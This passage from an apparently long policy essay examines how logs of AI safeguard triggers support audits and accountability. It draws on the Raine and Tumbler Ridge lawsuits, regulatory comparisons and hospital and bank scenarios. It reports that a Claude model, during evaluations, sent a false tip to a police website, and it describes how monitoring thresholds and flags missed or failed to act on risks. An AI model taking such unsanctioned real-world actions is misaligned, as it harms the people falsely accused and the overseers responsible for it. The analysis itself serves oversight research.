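Those standards are internal, which makes "as intended" a weaker requirement. A company could intend its classifier to catch half of all attacks, and an auditor could truthfully report that it was operating as intended. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the controls should ensure that models don't access systems "in unexpected ways". The September text also mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An auditor could reasonably treat a phishing classifier as part of cybersecurity, but a company could reply that the Accord covers how its models behave, not what a bank's customers ask for.

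The four commitments don't specify whether the auditors can read logs, send test messages or interview staff. The auditors' reports go to the company's board committee, and the company hasn't committed to giving them to the government or the public. This wording wouldn't have given METR's researchers, who couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, the right to do so.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so stricter qualifications might well bring it business. Her criticism still seems right, because two companies could meet the commitment with audits of very different depth. The Accord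 doesn't set an assurance level like those Brundage and colleagues propose.

Desai sees some progress in how auditors work. A professional body for accountants and a company that certifies AI agents now offer a joint service that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. Quarterly tests would suit safeguards better than an annual visit, though a provider could still change its model between tests.

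A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism. The Accord may still have some effect, since a signatory without an auditor in January will have to explain why to journalists and investors. The text also allows for the measures to become law later.

### The phishing rule under each instrument

The table shows what each instrument would require for the phishing rule on the bank's mortgage assistant, assuming that the bank is subject to EU law and that its model provider has signed the code of practice and the Accord.

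| Instrument | Must the bank record the rule? | Must it log the triggers? | May an outsider inspect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, assistant that only answers questions | No | No | No specific right |
| EU AI Act, assistant that also assesses credit, from 2 December 2027 | Probably, in its technical documentation | Probably, if they help to identify risks or monitor the system | Yes, the national authority |
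| EU rules for general-purpose models | No | No | The Commission can examine the provider's model, but has no specific right to see the bank's rule |
| EU code of practice | No | No | Evaluators test the provider's model for large-scale risks |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | No | No |
| The two federal bills | No, even if they passed | No | The first would allow government tests of the most advanced systems |
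| White House Accord | No | No | The provider's auditor might see the provider's own controls |

Even the requirements in the second row don't include an independent audit. Among systems on the Annex III list, the EU currently requires outside assessors only for biometric ones, so a bank would assess its own credit system. None of these instruments creates a public register of triggers like the EU's database of moderation decisions.

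The bank's auditor therefore depends mostly on contracts. Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers outside technology services that support a critical or important function of a bank. The contract for such a service must allow the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator to inspect the supplier. A mortgage chatbot may not count as critical or important. If it doesn't, the bank has to negotiate these rights itself. The bank should ask the provider to keep each trigger entry until the annual audit is over, give notice before it changes the model or a filter, and let the auditor send test messages without the provider closing the account.

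## How trigger records serve accountability

Unless a law or contract lets outsiders see a company's trigger records, they usually learn of an alarm only after something has gone badly wrong. The records can lead to accountability in Bovens's sense only if someone at the company reads the alarm and decides what to do. The people affected, or an authority, must then be able to question that decision, and someone must answer for it and face possible consequences. Lawsuits over two tragedies involving users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, show how much can go wrong after an alarm.

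### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the company's moderation system scored every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

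If these numbers are right, a high threshold wasn't the main problem. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the threshold for flagging was fairly low, and even a rule that acted only above 90% would have fired 23 times. The flags don't seem to have triggered any action. The parents point out that ChatGPT did refuse other requests, such as one for the full text of a copyrighted book.

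They blame changes in OpenAI's written guidelines for the model. They say that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI told the model to give users a space to feel heard and not to end the conversation, and in February 2025 it took self-harm off its list of disallowed content. A softer rule could be justified, because an abrupt refusal could also harm someone in distress. An audit trail with an approval entry for each change would show whether OpenAI had weighed that risk against the risk of continuing the conversation.

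The complaint also alleges that Adam's last photograph, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm. No usable threshold would have flagged it, so a log of triggers would have omitted it. The parents argue that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations, in which months of earlier messages would have made the photograph's meaning clear.

An auditor would first want to know where the scores came from. The complaint presents them as what OpenAI's systems recorded, but attributes the 0% to the Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. A score calculated afterwards can show what a detector was able to find, but not what the company's staff could have seen at the time.

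A log entry naming the concepts detected might have helped a reviewer see how urgent the case was. None of GAVEL's 23 concepts covers self-harm, so someone would have had to define new ones, such as "describes a past attempt" and "hides the plan from family". With those names in the log, a reviewer could have distinguished a boy in danger from a student writing about a sad novel, which isn't possible from a score of 0.6 alone. But the names would have made no difference if nobody read the flags, or if the rules required the system to continue anyway.

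OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the lawsuit, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described signs of risk dating back several years before he used it (Insurance Journal, 2025). Both sides' counts could be correct. To weigh them, a court needs the full conversations, which show what else ChatGPT wrote around those referrals. A log of only the flags would also omit OpenAI's best evidence.

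The complaint also cites OpenAI's test results. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in tests that the parents infer consisted of single messages. It scored 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The bank's auditor could also miss failures in longer conversations by sending every seeded phishing request as the first message of a new conversation.

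### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. OpenAI and the plaintiffs agree that an automated system flagged the account in June 2025, that staff reviewed it, and that nobody called the police, but they disagree about most of what happened in between.

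| Step | OpenAI's account | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The system detected a breach of the usage policy | The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Review | Staff found no credible and imminent planning that met the threshold for telling the police | The investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police |
| Decision | The head of global affairs had no part in it, and neither did public relations | The global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the recommendation |
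| Second account | OpenAI found it only after the attacker's name became public | OpenAI failed to act when she opened it |

The company's version comes from a letter to a Canadian minister by O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, and from a statement by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports Kwon's statement and describes the plaintiffs' claims. Seven families sued in April, and thirty more people sued in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police, which confirms that nobody alerted them but does not establish who made the decision.

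O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, because someone planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. The company would report the same account under the new criteria. This suggests the old criteria worked somewhat like a GAVEL rule that joins its concepts with "and", so one missing element could prevent a report.

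An entry that read "weapon, present; target, absent; date, absent" would have made that weakness easier to see. OpenAI could also have searched old entries for other accounts that met the looser criteria, without having people reread every conversation. But the entry would probably have made little difference to the decision in June 2025, because the reviewers could read the conversations themselves.

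The most important records in this dispute are those that show who made the decision and what employees recommended. One plaintiff, a teacher, alleges "on information and belief", meaning that she believes it but has no first-hand knowledge, that the head of global affairs or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by the plaintiffs' law firm, the Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to call the police. If the log named the person who decided and included the reviewers' recommendations and reasons, it could quickly confirm or refute much of this. An entry that read only "account banned" would omit the disagreement.

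That entry would also make the case look closed when it wasn't. The attacker opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for catching people who return after a ban missed it. Naming concepts wouldn't have linked the two accounts, since many people can discuss the same subject. A reviewer who bans someone for planning violence could instead record a date for checking whether that person has come back.

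*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy". This is hard to judge from one account now that everyone knows its owner was a killer. Most alarms about rare crimes are false, so a lower threshold would send more innocent people's conversations to the police. A fairer test would be to collect every account that OpenAI flagged for planning violence in June 2025, remove the names, and ask experienced reviewers who haven't read the attacker's conversations to apply the old criteria. If they judged her account a credible and imminent threat, the staff misapplied the rule or someone overruled them. If they didn't, the rule itself was probably at fault.

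For eight months, nobody outside OpenAI could ask about the decision because they didn't know about the flag. The flag became public after the attack, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and others reported it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them.

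In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting and keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed. McIntyre (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI argued conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games. By early December, a California judge had ordered the conversations released, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

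Readers will then be able to check the Government of British Columbia's (2026) claim of a "documented failure" by OpenAI to report "explicit, flagged threats". OpenAI's letter documents the flag and the decision not to report it. Readers will need the conversations to judge whether the threats were explicit, but the conversations won't show who at OpenAI made the decision.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

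In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. In October, Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

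A rule combining "submits a form" with "accuses someone of a crime" might have singled out the tip, and those concept names would have given a reviewer good reason to open the entry at once. But GAVEL's published list contains neither concept, and such a rule wouldn't have shortened the delay if the alarm had waited in a queue.

An auditor can find where a response was delayed by comparing the times of the action, the alarm, the first time someone read the alarm, and the notice to the people affected. If the alarm came within seconds but nobody read it for eight weeks, the company needs more reviewers or fewer false alarms. Better detection wouldn't help if someone read the alarm on the first day and the notice still took two months.

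### Who answers for which part

In these cases one company built the model, ran it and set the rules. Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations share that work, as in two hypothetical scenarios by Ojewale and colleagues. One involves the bank whose assistant gave a customer unsuitable mortgage advice. In the other, a hospital group's assistant drafts notes after patients' visits, and the group's patient safety office finds that patients with abnormal test results got their follow-up care late.

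| Role | Bank | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the underlying model | An outside provider | A vendor, which adapts an existing model |
| Trains it further | The bank's machine-learning team | The vendor |
| Approves its use | A model risk committee | Clinical leaders and an informatics committee |
| Sets the safeguards | The bank's engineers | Not specified |
| Makes the final decision | A loan officer | The clinician who edits the note |

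The bank's committee approves the model and the training data, while the engineers define the guardrails. The scenario includes no separate approval of the rules. If the phishing rule blocked help with CVs, the committee could say it had approved only the model, and the engineers could say nobody had told them what to allow. An approval entry for each rule would prevent this if the person who signs it has read the formula.

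In the scenario, the engineers set the guardrails to block clearly inappropriate content. Unsuitable mortgage advice can be polite and well written, so probably no rule would have fired, and the trigger log for that conversation would be empty. That wouldn't clear the bank, because somebody decided which harms the rules needed to cover, and the customer is entitled to ask why bad financial advice wasn't one of them. The bank has more to explain than the provider, because it chose to use a general model for mortgages and trained the model on its own material.

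The hospital's case depends more on what happened after the draft appeared. Suppose it had a rule to warn the clinician whenever a draft left out follow-up for an abnormal result. The records would then point to different people:

| What the records show | Who has most to explain |
|---|---|
| The rule was off | Whoever turned it off, and whoever approved that |
| The rule was on, but no warning appeared | The vendor, if it supplied the detector, and the hospital, if it never tested the detector on its own notes |
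| A warning appeared, and the clinician dismissed it | The clinician, unless most warnings were false |
| No rule covered missing follow-up | The committees that approved the rollout |

The third row is the most likely to produce an unfair result. The hospital expects clinicians to check every draft, so it can easily blame the one who signed the note. But if the software showed her 40 warnings a day and 38 were false, whoever set the threshold had taught her to ignore them. If false alarms multiplied after the vendor updated the model, the vendor would share the blame.

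To sort this out, investigators need a record of every warning, including the one that mattered, and of what each clinician did in response. Ojewale and colleagues would also have them ask how often clinicians accepted drafts with few edits. If nearly all of them did, clinicians mostly weren't following the instruction to check each draft, and the committees should have known.

Records this detailed also let managers watch their staff. A log of how fast each doctor dismisses warnings could help fix a bad rule, but it could also be used to rank doctors. Ojewale and colleagues warn that keeping logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and they want access to the logs to be auditable too. They also point out that audit trails move some of the burden of accountability from outside watchdogs to the companies that build and use the models. The hospital would be investigating itself with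 records it controls, so a patient whose treatment came late would still need someone independent to read them.

Even with good records, investigators at the bank would still have to interview staff to find out why this customer got bad advice, and those at the hospital would have to review patients' charts. A follow-up missing from the draft may have caused the delay, or the patient may have received the right instructions and missed the appointment.

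### Whether explanations help the reviewer

In all these cases a person has to judge an alarm. Experiments on other kinds of automated advice give reasons to doubt that an explanation from the software helps people judge better.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

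In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model in a series of experiments. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. Those who saw the calculation were better at anticipating a simple model's predictions, but worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

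Neither experiment used a safeguard's log or the names of concepts, so the results may not carry over. A fraud analyst who checks alarms all day differs from a volunteer pricing apartments, and a log entry like "click/enter, at this sentence" is easier to check than a list of weights. Even so, an analyst at the bank who opens an entry marked "create content, click/enter" already has phishing in mind, and may read a harmless email about a survey report as confirmation.

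Ojewale and colleagues suggest field experiments on whether people behave differently when an audit is possible. The bank could run its own small study to test how concept names affect an analyst's verdicts. For a random tenth of alarms, the software would show the analyst only the conversation, ask for a verdict, then reveal the concepts and let her revise it. A second analyst, who never sees the concepts, would judge the same conversations. If the first analyst's revisions mostly brought her verdicts closer to the second analyst's, the concept names would be helping. If they mostly turned correct dismissals into confirmed phishing, the bank should show the names only after the verdict.
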